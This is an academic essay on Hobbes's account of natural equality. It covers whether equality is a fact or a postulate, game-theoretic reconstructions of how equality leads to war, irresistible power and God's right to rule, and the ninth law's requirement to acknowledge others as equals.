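In the last case, a man who enjoys taking what he wants, or who hates taking orders, might reasonably refuse to submit. Hobbes could still remind him that the state of nature is poor as well as dangerous. This argument would persuade many strong people, but it would be less persuasive to a man who can make others work for him.

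Everyone can also be vulnerable even if the weakest cannot kill the strongest. A strong man has reason to want government if someone is likely enough to kill him, even if many others could not. Peleau's example of sick and timid people therefore does not refute Hobbes's case for government, since they are in danger too.

But they raise the question of who the peace would include. If everyone can kill everyone, each person has some reason to make peace with all the others. If only some people are dangerous, the strong could make peace with them and exclude the rest, or rule them. Hobbes allows something like this in *De Cive*, where he says a healthy man may rightfully force a sick one, or an adult a child, to give a guarantee of future obedience. Common vulnerability can give everyone a reason to want a government without giving the strong a reason to treat the harmless as equals.

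People also act on the risk they think they run. Hobbes describes men of "a fiery spirit" who overestimate their own strength and claim more respect than others. If such a man believes his risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 10, he may see little need for government, and will probably die within seven fights. He could learn from a conclusion Hobbes draws before defining equals, that nobody who relies on his own strength has reason to think himself by nature above others. The frailty of the body supports this conclusion much better than it supports the claim that all people are equal.

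Hoekstra is the main proponent of the postulate reading, but he still relies on a factual premise about human beings. He says that Hobbes's argument would fail if natural inequalities were overwhelming, widespread and manifest, so he has to assume that they are not all three. An overwhelming advantage would make a person so safe that he did not need government. If only one person had such an advantage, the others would still have reason to want protection from one another. Someone who did not know he had such an advantage would have the same reason as everyone else to seek peace.

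## How equality is supposed to lead to war

The best evidence for the factual reading is Hobbes's explanation of why people fight. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he treats equality as a cause of war, and it is hard to see how equality could cause war if it were only something people ought to grant one another. His marginal notes give the steps of the argument as "From Equality Proceeds Diffidence", or distrust, and then "From Diffidence Warre".

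### The chain in chapter 13

The argument has seven steps:

1. People are roughly equal in ability.
2. So they have equal hope of getting what they want.
3. If two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.
4. So anyone who farms, builds or holds good land can expect others to come and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. Whoever takes it is then in the same danger from someone else.
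5. So people distrust one another.
6. The most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or striking first. A man masters as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power great enough to endanger him.
7. Everyone has this reason to strike first, so the state of nature is a state of war.

The argument depends most on its third step. Two people can want the same field whether or not they are equal, but if one is plainly stronger, the other may leave it to him. Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, explains this with a race for an apple. The slower runner's speed gets him nothing, because only the excess of one person's power over another's counts. Hobbes wrote in *The Elements of Law* that equal powers "oppose, destroy one another", so a contest between equals remains unsettled.

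Hobbes's argument also requires some things to be scarce. Daniel Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that local or temporary shortages are enough. People who have once had to fight for food will try to get more than they need, so as not to depend on the next fight. They will also grow less if they expect to lose the harvest, which makes further shortages more likely.

Besides competition and diffidence, Hobbes names glory as a principal cause of quarrel. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Hoekstra thinks having three causes strengthens the argument, because conflict follows whether people are mainly greedy, timid or proud, and follows sooner in a mixed population, where the timid have more to fear. Glory does not depend on equal ability the way competition does, since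 a weak man can resent a strong man's contempt. But Hobbes says that a man avenges contempt only "as far as he dares", and a weak man may not dare to fight a strong one.

### Gauthier, Kavka and Hampton

Three philosophers did most to restate Hobbes's argument from equality to war in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. David Gauthier began this work with *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), and many later writers have followed him in asking whether the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both attack than if neither does. Gauthier compared Hobbes's problem to disarmament, where two states may each prefer to keep their weapons although both would gain if neither had any.

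In a prisoner's dilemma, both players rank the possible results in the same order, so the reconstruction assumes equality of preference rather than of strength. One player may be stronger, provided the weaker still prefers fighting back to giving in. Rough equality of ability makes that preference likely, because a person with a fair chance of winning has a reason to resist.

Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), used game theory to study both the state of nature and the way out of it. According to Eggers, she accepts that the prisoner's dilemma fits what she calls the "rationality account of conflict" in chapter 13. She finds the same dilemma in making and keeping the social contract, so keeping it would be irrational. If she is right, the reasoning that leads people into war also prevents them from agreeing to end it. Eggers replies that Hobbes only had to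 show that no rational person would want to live in the state of nature, not how people could leave it.

In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka divided people into "dominators", who enjoy conquest, and "moderates", who want only to live safely. Moderates would rather live in peace than conquer a peaceful neighbour, so two moderates are in what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would hold back if sure that the other would too.

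Eggers builds on this division to explain why moderates would still attack. A moderate often cannot tell whether he is facing a dominator, and his worst outcome is to hold back while the other attacks. If he follows *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, he attacks. Equality matters here too, because a moderate strong enough to ignore dominators would have no need to strike first.

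### When submission replaces war

A small example with invented numbers shows how much equality the argument needs. Take Hoekstra's Alpha and Gamma again, with the closer odds: in a fight, Alpha wins 6 times in 10 and Gamma wins 4 times in 10. Each can attack, or can hold back and give in if the other attacks. To each of them, getting everything is worth 10, living in peace 7, living as the other's servant 3, and death 0. If both attack, they fight to the death, so Alpha can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Gamma 0.4 × 10 = 4. Alpha's result comes first in each cell:

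| Odds 6 to 4 | Gamma attacks | Gamma holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha attacks** | 6, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Alpha holds back** | 3, 10 | 7, 7 |

If Gamma attacks, Alpha gets 6 by attacking and 3 by giving in, so he attacks. If Gamma holds back, Alpha gets 10 by attacking and 7 by keeping the peace, so he still attacks. Gamma reasons in the same way, since attacking gets him 4 rather than 3 if Alpha attacks and 10 rather than 7 if Alpha holds back. Both therefore attack, and Alpha gets 6 and Gamma 4, although each would have got 7 if both had kept the peace. Hobbes's war follows even though Alpha has a clear advantage.

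Now suppose that Alpha wins 9 times in 10 and that nothing else changes:

| Odds 9 to 1 | Gamma attacks | Gamma holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha attacks** | 9, 1 | 10, 3 |
| **Alpha holds back** | 3, 10 | 7, 7 |

Alpha still does better by attacking, whatever Gamma does. But if Alpha attacks, Gamma now gets 1 by fighting and 3 by giving in, so he gives in, and Alpha becomes his master without a fight. Alpha also no longer has a reason to regret the war, since he would rather fight Gamma (9) than live beside him in peace (7).

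With these numbers, Gamma resists an attack only if he has more than a 3 in 10 chance of winning. The threshold depends on how bad it is for him to serve Alpha. If servitude were worth only 0.5 to him, he would fight with any chance above 1 in 20, but if it were worth 5, he would give in even with a 4 in 10 chance. War therefore requires less equality when people find subjection harder to bear.

The tables also help with a dispute about which game Hobbes was describing. Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna proposed the game of chicken, in which each player would rather back down than have both fight. Eggers objects that a man under attack will usually defend himself, and may die before he can surrender. This is a good objection when the odds are close, but at 9 to 1 Gamma does prefer backing down. He still should if Alpha spares only half of those who give in, because half of 3 is more than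 1. Under maximin, Gamma would also submit, since fighting is now worse than giving in. The same rule led the cautious moderate to attack when fighting was better.

Eggers traces the war to contests over things that both people need to stay alive, such as the last food in a bad winter. Someone who gives up the food will certainly die, so he fights however poor his chances are. War would then require scarcity but hardly any equality. But this holds only if the stronger man will not feed the weaker one. Hobbes says that invaders may take a man's liberty instead of his life, and a master has to feed a servant to keep him working.

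The tables describe a single encounter, and people who expect to meet again might do better by cooperating for as long as the other does. Hoekstra doubts that this would bring peace, because first encounters in the state of nature may be deadly, killing a dangerous neighbour removes a future risk, and nobody can count on meeting the same person again. Still, equality does not always push people towards war. It would help cooperation when people meet repeatedly, because Alpha has to fear retaliation only from someone who can hurt him.

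### Whether the chain needs any moral premise

Hobbes explains the war in chapter 13 without first claiming that people have a right to attack one another. Lecture notes from Pomona College make this point and connect it with Kavka's remark that a "Lockean" argument would be good enough. John Locke denied that people in the state of nature have that right, but still thought they would need a government to keep the peace. A man who reasonably fears an attack has a reason to strike first, whether or not his enemy has a right to attack him.

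Gary Herbert (2009), in *The Non-Normative Nature of Hobbesian Natural Law*, extends the factual reading from the causes of war to right and law. He argues against recent interpreters who find in Hobbes a theory of morally permissible conduct. He reads Hobbes's natural right as a set of hypotheses about human nature that observation can test, not as a normative postulate (an assumption about what people may or ought to do). On this reading, the laws of nature are only consistent principles of self-interest, or "the logic of natural right", which Hobbes based on his physics and psychology.

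This reading fits the order of *Leviathan*, in which Hobbes describes the passions before the laws of nature. It also fits his statement that these laws are conclusions about what preserves people. If Herbert is right, the ninth law is advice to people who need peace, and anyone deciding whether to follow it must look at his own situation.

But some of the language in chapter 13 is hard to read as psychology. Hobbes says that increasing one's dominion over others is necessary to a man's conservation and therefore "ought to be allowed him". This is a claim about what others may hold against him, not a prediction of what he will do. Hobbes also condemns cruelty, which he defines as hurting people without reason, and Hoekstra takes him to mean that it is wrong even in the state of nature. Herbert could answer that cruelty is merely imprudent, because it provokes war. "Ought to be allowed" would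 be harder for him to explain, since it is not obviously in a victim's interest to allow others to increase their dominion.

Even if Hobbes's theory of right is normative, his explanation of how equality leads to war uses only claims about what people want, fear and can do. Those claims can be true or false, and the one about ability is open to several objections.

### Equal hope without equal ability

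Hobbes says that equality of hope "ariseth" from equality of ability. But people act on the chances they think they have. A weak man who believes he can win will try to take the same field as a strong one, and two men of equal strength may both keep away if each thinks the other is stronger. Hobbes therefore needs equal *presumption* at this step, meaning that each person thinks his own chance is about as good as anyone else's.

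Eggers defends the text as it stands. He says that in *Leviathan* the hope is realistic, and that people form it because they see that they are equal. He contrasts this with *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, where Hobbes gave irrational self-conceit a larger part in causing the war. Yet in the paragraph before this step, Hobbes says that nearly all men think themselves wiser than nearly everyone else. Such vanity could give people equal hope even if their abilities were unequal.

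Vanity can start a war, but explaining why the war would continue among people who learn from it requires something closer to real equality. Overconfident people may learn their mistake when they lose fights or see people like themselves lose. If people really are nearly equal, however, experience will not teach them to give way.

### Visible superiority and uncertainty

If everyone could see who would win, and expected the same person to win next year, the weaker would have no reason to hope and the argument would fail at its second step. Pomona College's *The state of nature*, another set of lecture notes, gives the example of the United States and Canada, which are not seriously likely to go to war because one is so much stronger. The two countries are also allies with close economic ties, so the difference in strength may not be the reason.

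According to Field, Hobbes thinks a parent's overwhelming strength amounts to the child's implicit agreement to obey, so that a family is a little commonwealth. The same happens when adults submit to a conqueror. Hobbes therefore accepts that great inequality can end a war. He must suppose that such inequality is rare, hidden or temporary in the state of nature.

Hoekstra's summary of chapter 13 gives three reasons why differences between people would not produce a stable hierarchy. The strong remain vulnerable to the weak, someone who is weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and few people think they are inferior. The other defences of the argument from equality to war mostly develop the first two reasons.

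One of them is uncertainty about who would win. Suppose that Gamma cannot judge a stranger's strength. He knows that two strangers in three are his equals, against whom he would win half the time, and that the third is someone like Alpha, whom he would beat only once in ten fights. His chance against a stranger is then:

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.37

This is above 3 in 10, the point at which he prefers fighting to servitude, so he resists every stranger, including the strong ones he would have submitted to if he had recognised them. Their superiority does not prevent war here because he cannot see it.

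Uncertainty does not always lead to war. If only one stranger in three were Gamma's equal and the other two were like Alpha, his chance would fall to about 0.23, and he would give in to everyone, including his equals. Uncertainty makes people act on what is usual, so rough equality has to be usual for war to follow. Hoekstra makes a similar point about Hobbes's method in general. He thinks the argument starts from premises that are generally but not universally true, so a few giants would not refute it.

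Another defence is that even the victor has to sleep. In the 9 to 1 table, the conflict ends when Gamma submits, but in life he can still kill Alpha in his sleep. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a captive kept in chains has no obligation to his master and may kill him. So Alpha has to trust his captives, guard them or kill them, and even a small risk becomes serious if he runs it every night. This defence works well if Alpha lives alone with his captives, but it is weaker if he has loyal guards.

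### Groups

The difficulty that guards raise appears in Hobbes's own example of how distrust begins, where a farmer with only his own strength faces invaders with "forces united". The fight is very unequal, and the farmer's best choice may be to surrender. Hobbes adds only that the invader will be "in the like danger of another". The equality that matters to this step is that any winner may later lose to someone else.

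Field traces a change in how Hobbes thought about groups. In *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, Hobbes measured people's power by their own faculties and did not count their friends or riches separately. He expected alliances without a common ruler to last no longer than the danger or booty that brought them together, because envy and disagreement would break them up. In *Leviathan*, he held that people's power comes largely from their relations with others, and that individuals' powers constantly combine even without a covenant. This view is more realistic, but it makes the first step of the chain harder to defend, because people with similar bodies and minds may have very different numbers of followers.

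Hobbes's best reply is that alliances shift. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he argues that joining a small group does not make people safe, because a few extra men on either side are enough to decide a fight. A band of five that dominates a band of four will be outnumbered if two newcomers join its rivals. While groups are small and people can change sides, no advantage is secure, so even the members of the strongest band have reason to distrust their neighbours.

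The reply works less well for groups that are large or hold together for other reasons. Hoekstra notes that Hobbes is inconsistent about families, sometimes placing them in the state of nature and sometimes saying that there is no state of nature where a family has authority. If families count, a household with ten grown sons has an advantage over a widow with one that may last for decades. Hobbes also applies his account of war to kings, although he knew that kingdoms differed in size and strength. He adds that this kind of war does not make the kings' subjects miserable, because the kings protect their subjects' industry.

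Hobbes could accept that some group might become dominant. If its members obey one leader and outsiders submit to him, he is sovereign over all of them and the war among them is over. Government in Hobbes's theory works much like Alpha's superiority in the 9 to 1 table, because the sovereign is so much stronger than any subject that resistance is a bad choice. A group that was strong enough to be safe from everyone else but did not want to govern them would hurt his argument, because its members would have a sovereign and no reason to share their peace with outsiders.

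### The factual premise that survives

The chain does not require equality of faculties, since war can follow when one side wins 6 fights in 10. Nor does it require that the weakest person can kill the strongest, because a strong man has enough reason to strike first if he fears several people of middling strength. But it does require one factual premise about human beings: *in the state of nature, people do not generally face anyone, alone or in a group, whose superiority is large, obvious and lasting.*

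Superiority prevents war only if it is large, obvious and lasting. If it is small, the weaker party still does better by fighting than by giving in. If it is large but hidden, people will resist someone they would otherwise have submitted to. And if it is large and obvious but temporary, the weak can wait for the strong man to fall asleep or lose his allies, so he has reason to attack them first.

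This premise is close to the assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hobbes, but it does not require people to be similar. They could differ greatly in strength and wit, as long as those differences were hard to judge or alliances kept changing who had the advantage. How much more powerful someone must be before others submit also depends on how much they hate serving another person, and so on their pride as well as their power.

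## Equal natural right and the exception of irresistible power

Two people can be very unequal in strength and still have the same right. Equality of right means that no one is by nature subject to another, so all have the same natural liberty. Hoekstra observes that Hobbes asserts this more definitely than any equality of strength or wit. Hobbes writes in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that "all men equally, are by Nature Free". In *The Elements of Law* (part 2, chapter 1), he says that people have equal right by nature, so any inequality of right must come from the power of the commonwealth.

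People are equally "free" here in the sense that they have no obligation to a master. A wrestler may be able to take a sick man's bread, but the sick man has no duty to hand it over. "Free" cannot have its official meaning from *Leviathan*, where Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external impediments. Hoekstra points out that by that definition, someone living among mountains and streams would be less free than someone living on a plain.

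### Why no one is by nature subject to another

In chapter 21, Hobbes writes that a man can have no obligation except one that comes from "some Act of his own". Being born is not an act, and neither is being weaker or less clever than a neighbour. So nobody can be born a subject, and a man's talents cannot by themselves make others his subjects.

The argument for the right of nature reaches the same conclusion. Hobbes derives the right from self-protection without mentioning how strong or clever anyone is, so his argument gives the weak and the strong the same right.

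If everyone has a right to everything, everyone has a right to rule everyone else as well as a right to independence. Hobbes accepts this in chapter 15 of *De Cive*, where he calls the right of ruling over all as ancient as nature itself. These rights can conflict without contradiction because nobody has a duty to obey. As he puts it in *The Elements of Law*, "one man invadeth with right, and another with right resisteth". Equality of right therefore protects nobody from conquest, and only rules out a conqueror's claim that his victims were already his subjects.

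One paragraph of *The Elements of Law* favours the view that the right does not depend on ability. Hobbes calls the right nearly useless against someone "as strong, or stronger", so the weaker man must have a right that he cannot enforce. The same paragraph could be read the other way, because it says that each person may possess, use and enjoy all things "he will and can". If "can" limits the right, strong people have more of it than weak ones. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes is not always clear about whether people have a right to do what they are unable to do.

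### An old doctrine and its radical use

Hoekstra shows that natural equality was a commonplace idea long before Hobbes, though some modern scholars treat it as his great innovation. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote in the early third century that by natural law all people are born free and are equal. Gregory the Great, pope in the late sixth century, taught that all human beings are equal by nature and that pride is the beginning of every other sin. Luther cited him on natural equality in 1520. By Hobbes's time the Jesuits Molina, Bellarmine and Suárez had all declared people naturally free and equal. When the royalist Robert Filmer attacked the doctrine in *Patriarcha*, soon after 1628, he complained that it was a common opinion even among defenders of kings.

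Most of these writers did not want to change how people lived. Roman law called slavery contrary to the law of nature but allowed it under the law of nations. Augustine thought that equality belonged to the original human condition and that coercive rule became necessary after the Fall. Meier (2018), in *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes's Leviathan*, notes that nearly all of Hobbes's contemporaries who accepted natural equality in this sense also believed in a natural or divinely ordained hierarchy. The Jesuits could use equality to justify subordination, on the grounds that if nobody is born a subordinate, people who are subordinate now must have become so through their own choices.

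The civil war made the doctrine harder to control. In 1642 Henry Parker, who wrote for Parliament, argued that power originally belonged to the people. His royalist opponents tried to limit what followed from natural equality rather than deny it. John Maxwell conceded that everyone is born free from slavery, but not exempt from lawful government. The Levellers, a radical movement of the 1640s, used the old formulas from Roman law and Christian teaching to attack existing privileges.

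At the army's debates in Putney in October 1647, the officer Henry Ireton argued that equal natural right would give everyone a right to everything, which he evidently thought absurd. Hobbes had accepted the same conclusion in *De Cive* five years earlier. He thought it showed why people must give up this right to a sovereign.

This did not reassure the Earl of Clarendon, a royalist whom Meier quotes. He called Hobbes a "faithful Leveller" and accused him of malice towards the nobility because Hobbes made honours depend on merit. Clarendon was wrong about the government Hobbes wanted, but he saw that a noble family has no natural claim to its rank if all right is equal until a sovereign makes it unequal.

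### Whether the right depends on equal strength

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that Hobbes had emphasized the wrong kind of equality. In *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672, book 3, chapter on natural equality), he accepts that a weaker man can kill a stronger one, which gives people a reason to be careful whom they attack. But the equality that matters to Pufendorf is equality of right, which comes from an obligation to live sociably that binds every human being equally. Someone with great natural advantages therefore has no more licence to injure others than anyone else.

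Hobbes also believed in equality of right, but he meant a liberty that each person may use against the rest, whereas Pufendorf's equal right brings duties towards other people from the start. Pufendorf's criticism is more serious if Hobbes's equal right itself depends on equal strength, because Hobbes would then have no other equality to appeal to if people's strength were unequal.

A sentence in *The Elements of Law* suggests that Hobbes derives the right of self-protection from the equality of people's forces. In part 1, chapter 14, paragraph 13, he says that the right "proceedeth from danger, and that danger from the equality between men's forces". If he does derive it this way, every objection to the claim that people's forces are equal is also an objection to the right.

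Hoekstra replies that Hobbes assumes the right in this passage and does not derive it. He reconstructs the argument like this:

1. People have a right to protect themselves by their own judgment and power as long as they lack the security that would make this unnecessary.
2. Their forces are equal enough to leave them without that security.
3. So they keep the right.

On this account, equality of forces explains why people still have the right, but not where it comes from. The order of the chapter supports this account, since Hobbes argues for the right in paragraphs 6 to 10 without appealing to equal strength and mentions danger from equal forces only afterwards. Meier also denies that Hobbes derives natural right from natural equality, and names Hampton among those who think he does. In her view, natural equality is simply each person's equal right to pursue self-preservation.

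Another reason to reject the derivation is that it gives the right to the wrong person. Suppose Alpha is far stronger than Gamma. Gamma is then in more danger than if their forces were equal, while Alpha is in hardly any. If the right came from danger, Gamma would have plenty of it and Alpha very little. But Hobbes says in the same paragraph that the stronger party may rule the weaker.

Hoekstra's version has trouble with this case too. If people keep the right only while they lack security, a man whom nobody could threaten would lose it, but Hobbes says that he would keep it. The account in *De Cive*, chapter 15, avoids the problem because everyone starts with the right, regardless of power, and mutual fear is the reason for giving it up. Differences in power therefore affect only who has a reason to give up the right.

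### The infant, the captive and God

The rest of paragraph 13 is about people who have someone else in their power. Hobbes argues that if it is reasonable to fight an equal, there is "much more reason" to stop someone from becoming an equal. A man who holds an infant, a feeble person or a beaten enemy may therefore demand the best guarantee they can give of future obedience.

An infant cannot kill anyone, which is why Hobbes restricts equality of strength to "men of mature age". A parent has reason to rule a child because of what the child will become. Hobbes thinks it would contradict our own aim of safety to let such a person go and "suffer him at once to gather strength and be our enemy". The argument is much weaker for people who will always be feeble, since they will never be dangerous, but Hobbes includes them without comment.

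It is not clear whether an infant has an equal right. Hobbes gives the right to "every man by nature", but his argument makes each person the judge of his own danger, and an infant cannot judge this. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes bases parents' authority on the child's consent, under a heading that says they acquire dominion "Not By Generation, But By Contract". This fits his principle that every obligation arises from an act of the person obliged. But he had said in *The Elements of Law* that nobody can make a covenant with those who by nature cannot declare that they accept it. He would do better to say that an infant is merely in its parent's power, and becomes a subject only when it is old enough to agree.

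The captive is an easier case. He and the victor had the same right before they fought, and winning gives the victor only the opportunity to use that right. A prisoner in chains owes his captor no obedience, so both keep their natural liberty even though their power is unequal.

The victor is also far from invincible. He wants a guarantee because he fears what his prisoner may do later, and the prisoner's friends may be on their way. Yet from cases like these Hobbes concludes "that irresistible might in the state of nature is right". In chapter 1 of *De Cive* he likewise concludes that a sure and irresistible power gives a right to rule those who cannot resist. The examples show only that a man may use a temporary advantage to avoid a future danger, which leaves open what someone may do if he has no danger to avoid.

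God is in that position. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power, not from any obedience human beings owe him in gratitude for creating them. He says the same power gives God the right to make people suffer even if they have not sinned. His example is Job, an innocent man who asks why he has been afflicted. God answers by pointing to his own power, asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

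In *De Cive*, Hobbes distinguishes two kinds of natural obligation. In the first, physical obstacles take away liberty, and in this sense even the heavens obey the laws of their creation. In the second, hope or fear takes it away, when a weaker party despairs of resisting and has to yield. People owe God this second kind of obedience because they are weak. In a note, Hobbes asks which of two omnipotent beings would have to obey the other. He expects the answer to be neither, and infers that people are subject to God because they are not omnipotent.

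People are therefore subject to God by nature, without any covenant. This is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's statement in chapter 21 that all obligation arises from an act of one's own. He could restrict the statement to obligations between human beings, or count yielding as an act. The conflict is also less sharp because, although God's power extends to everyone, *Part II* counts as his subjects only those who believe that he governs the world and has given them commands. Atheists are his "Enemies". God's irresistible power lets him do what he likes to them, but it does not make them his subjects in the proper sense.

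God's case raises a further difficulty, because the right of nature is a liberty to preserve oneself and God does not need to preserve himself. So the argument that gives human beings a right to everything cannot give God one. Hobbes nonetheless calls God's right to reign a "Right of Nature". Perhaps he means only that God has no reason to refrain from reigning. The original argument would fit a human being with irresistible power better than it fits God, because that person would still need food to survive.

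### A person nobody could resist

Hobbes considers such a human being in *De Cive*, chapter 15, as a step towards explaining God's right:

1. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People have reason to give this right up because they fear one another, and their roughly equal powers lead to a war that would destroy them.
3. If one man were so powerful that all the others together could not resist him, he would have no such reason.
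4. So he would keep the right to rule them.

*Leviathan* repeats the argument more briefly. Part II states that nothing would have stood against a man of irresistible power, had one existed, using it to rule and to protect himself and everyone else as he saw fit.

In the four steps, the weakest person alive has the same original right to rule as the irresistible man, who is different because he never has to give it up. The steps therefore do not show that might makes right, although people sometimes summarise them that way. Hobbes's sovereign also keeps his original right. According to chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, subjects lay down their own rights and so strengthen the sovereign to use a right to punish that he already had. But unlike the irresistible man, the sovereign is strong only because other people obey him.

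Hobbes's wording is sometimes stronger than his argument supports. He says that dominion over all men "adhaereth naturally" to those whose power is irresistible, which sounds like authority and not just a retained liberty. If it is only a liberty, other people do nothing wrong by resisting, even if resistance is hopeless. Field argues that Hobbes conflated the capacity to produce effects with the authority to command in his early works, but separated them in *Leviathan*. In chapter 31, however, he still derives the authority directly from the capacity.

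Pufendorf also objected that superior force could compel people but could not oblige them, so someone merely compelled might throw it off whenever he got the chance. Hobbes would answer that the obligation comes from weakness. Weakness gives people a good reason to submit, but only while they remain weak. That may be enough for Hobbes, who wants to know what people have reason to do to preserve themselves, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a rightful ruler deserves obedience even from people who could safely disobey him.

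Irresistible power is a very high standard, since a man who has it must be safe from both alliances and secret plots. The argument in *De Cive* covers alliances, because it describes a man stronger than all the rest "with joyned forces". Hobbes covers plots later in the same chapter, in a remark about oaths. He imagines a ruler whom no human power could resist and from whom his subjects could not hide any malice. Nobody would need to swear an oath to such a ruler, since he could detect and punish every broken promise. A tyrant with a large army does not meet this standard if he cannot tell which of his cooks wants to poison him.

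Hobbes did not think any human being had irresistible power. Immediately after saying that irresistible might is right, he adds that no man is strong enough to be sure of preserving himself "for any long time" in a state of war. This is a claim about human beings as he knew them, and new means of power, including artificial intelligence, could in principle make it false.

Lloyd, in her 2009 book on Hobbes's moral philosophy, suggests a way to reconcile the exception with the theory. The state of nature is a condition in which nobody owes anyone obedience, so Hobbes has to posit enough equality to prevent natural rulers from emerging. Equality is then part of the description of the case he wants to study, and a world with an irresistible man is a different case. This makes the theory consistent, but nobody can use it to determine which case he is in.

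Even on the postulate reading, then, a fact about power limits whom Hobbes's argument for a covenant applies to. The argument still applies when power is very unequal. At odds of 9 to 1, Gamma may give in without a fight, but Alpha still has some reason to want a settlement, because he has something to fear from Gamma and from everyone else. Alpha would stop needing a covenant, and would lose any reason of safety to follow the ninth law and acknowledge the others as equals, only if all of them together could do nothing to him. If he chose not to rule them, they could still make a covenant among themselves, but it could not protect them from him.

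## Equality as something people must acknowledge

Hobbes's ninth law of nature tells people to acknowledge one another as equals. In his chapter in Lloyd's collection, Hoekstra argues that Hobbes calls people equal because they ought to treat one another as equals, and that they ought to do so because they will have no peace otherwise. Many readers, including Victor Goldschmidt according to Hoekstra, suppose instead that people should acknowledge one another as equals because they are equal.

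### Four statements of the requirement

Hobbes stated the requirement twice in *The Elements of Law* and once each in *De Cive* and *Leviathan*. He gave a different reason each time:

| Passage | Why people should grant equality even if some are superior | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| *The Elements of Law*, part 1, chapter 14 | A weaker man can easily destroy a stronger one | "Admit" equality among themselves |
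| *The Elements of Law*, part 1, chapter 17 | People would never agree on who the superior ones were | Acknowledge one another as equals |
| *De Cive*, chapter 3 | They would fight over who was to rule | "Esteem" one another as equal |
| *Leviathan*, chapter 15 | People who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms | Acknowledge one another as equals by nature |

Only the earliest passage depends on how easily people can kill one another. Hobbes puts it near the start of his account of the state of nature, before he sets out any law of nature, and he does not say in his own voice that people are equal until late in the chapter. Hoekstra therefore reads the passage as a warning that strong and clever people provoke the weak at great peril, so they should claim no more than equality. On this reading, the danger gives people a reason to *admit* equality but does not show that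 they are equal. The chapter's first heading, "Men by nature equal", counts against Hoekstra's reading.

In the same chapter, Hobbes explains that the warning will not be enough, because moderate people, who seek only equality, are still in danger from vain people, who hope to be superior even when they are weaker. Hoekstra notes that Hobbes leaves out people who hope to be superior and really are stronger, presumably to avoid encouraging them.

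In the later versions, Hobbes argues from what people will accept. *De Cive* describes a contest over who will rule, and *Leviathan* describes people refusing an offer of peace. In both books, the law requiring people to acknowledge equality comes directly after a law against showing hatred or contempt.

### The argument behind the law

The version in *Leviathan* is very short. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

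1. Reason requires everyone to seek peace wherever there is hope of it. (*Normative*)
2. Nobody can have a secure peace without the agreement of the people he would otherwise have to fight. (*Factual*)
3. Those people think themselves at least his equals, and people who think so refuse peace on unequal terms. (*Factual*)
4. So he can have peace only by granting equal terms. (*Factual, from 2 and 3*)
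5. If reason requires an end, it also requires the means without which nobody can reach that end. (*Normative*)
6. So reason requires everyone to admit equality, whether or not people are equal. (*Normative*)

Hobbes states the principle about means in *De Cive* to explain why people who mediate for peace must have safe passage. Seeking peace is his first law of nature. The normative premises are therefore his own, although their force depends on what kind of law a law of nature is, which is disputed.

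The argument does not assume that people are actually equal, and adding that premise would not help, because peace depends on what people believe about their standing and how they treat one another. Those who think themselves superior will provoke the others even if all are equal, and those treated as inferior will fight if they believe themselves equal, even if they are not.

Hobbes says that if nature has made people equal, "that equalitie is to be acknowledged". His wording suggests that the fact is reason enough, but the reason is the need for peace. A fact does not always give people a reason to acknowledge it. A man may have an ugly neighbour, for example, but Hobbes's law against contempt forbids him to say so, again for the sake of peace.

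Hoekstra takes "think themselves equall" to mean that people think themselves *at least* equal, which fits Hobbes's remark that nearly everyone considers himself wiser than nearly everyone else. This is a problem for the claim that people refuse unequal terms, because it is unclear why those who think themselves superior would settle for equal ones.

Hoekstra points out that if everyone in a group claims to be hungry, they may all be right, but if everyone claims to be superior to the rest, they cannot all be right. No ranking could satisfy them all, and almost any would place many of them lower than they place themselves. Equal terms may be nobody's first choice, but they do not require anyone to accept being beneath someone else. Hoekstra concludes only that people are more likely to live by a doctrine of natural equality than by any particular one of natural hierarchy.

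The argument still relies on a claim about human nature. If most people were content with a low rank, their superiors could have peace without admitting equality. The postulate reading therefore replaces a premise about people's strength with one about their pride, which could also be false.

### Aristotle's natural rulers

Hobbes directs the law against Aristotle's doctrine of natural rulers and natural slaves in the first book of the *Politics*. In *De Cive*, he calls this doctrine the foundation of Aristotle's whole political science and complains that it distinguishes master from servant by "naturall knowledge, or ignorance" rather than by consent.

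Aristotle's doctrine of natural inequality was less dominant than Hobbes made it sound. Hoekstra notes that Aristotle was answering earlier writers who believed in natural equality, and that many of his later followers dropped the doctrine. Filmer even argued against contemporaries who thought Aristotle had taught that people are naturally equal. But Thomas Aquinas, the most influential of Aristotle's followers on this question, held that superior ability is a gift from God and that natural inferiors are bound to obey.

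Hobbes thought people should not teach the doctrine that some are natural rulers, even if it were true. In *The Elements of Law*, he says that it gives people "colour and pretences" for disturbing one another's peace. A man who believes in natural rulers usually counts himself among them. The people he places below him reject the doctrine, or accept it and claim a higher place. Since they have no agreed test of superiority, they are likely to fight about it.

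Better evidence might not settle the quarrel. In his dedication to *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, Hobbes contrasts mathematics, which compares only figures and motions, with the kind of learning that "compareth men" and affects their right and profit. Nobody loses anything from a theorem about triangles, but Hobbes says a man will oppose reason whenever it is against him. So even a sound proof that some people were natural slaves would probably not persuade them.

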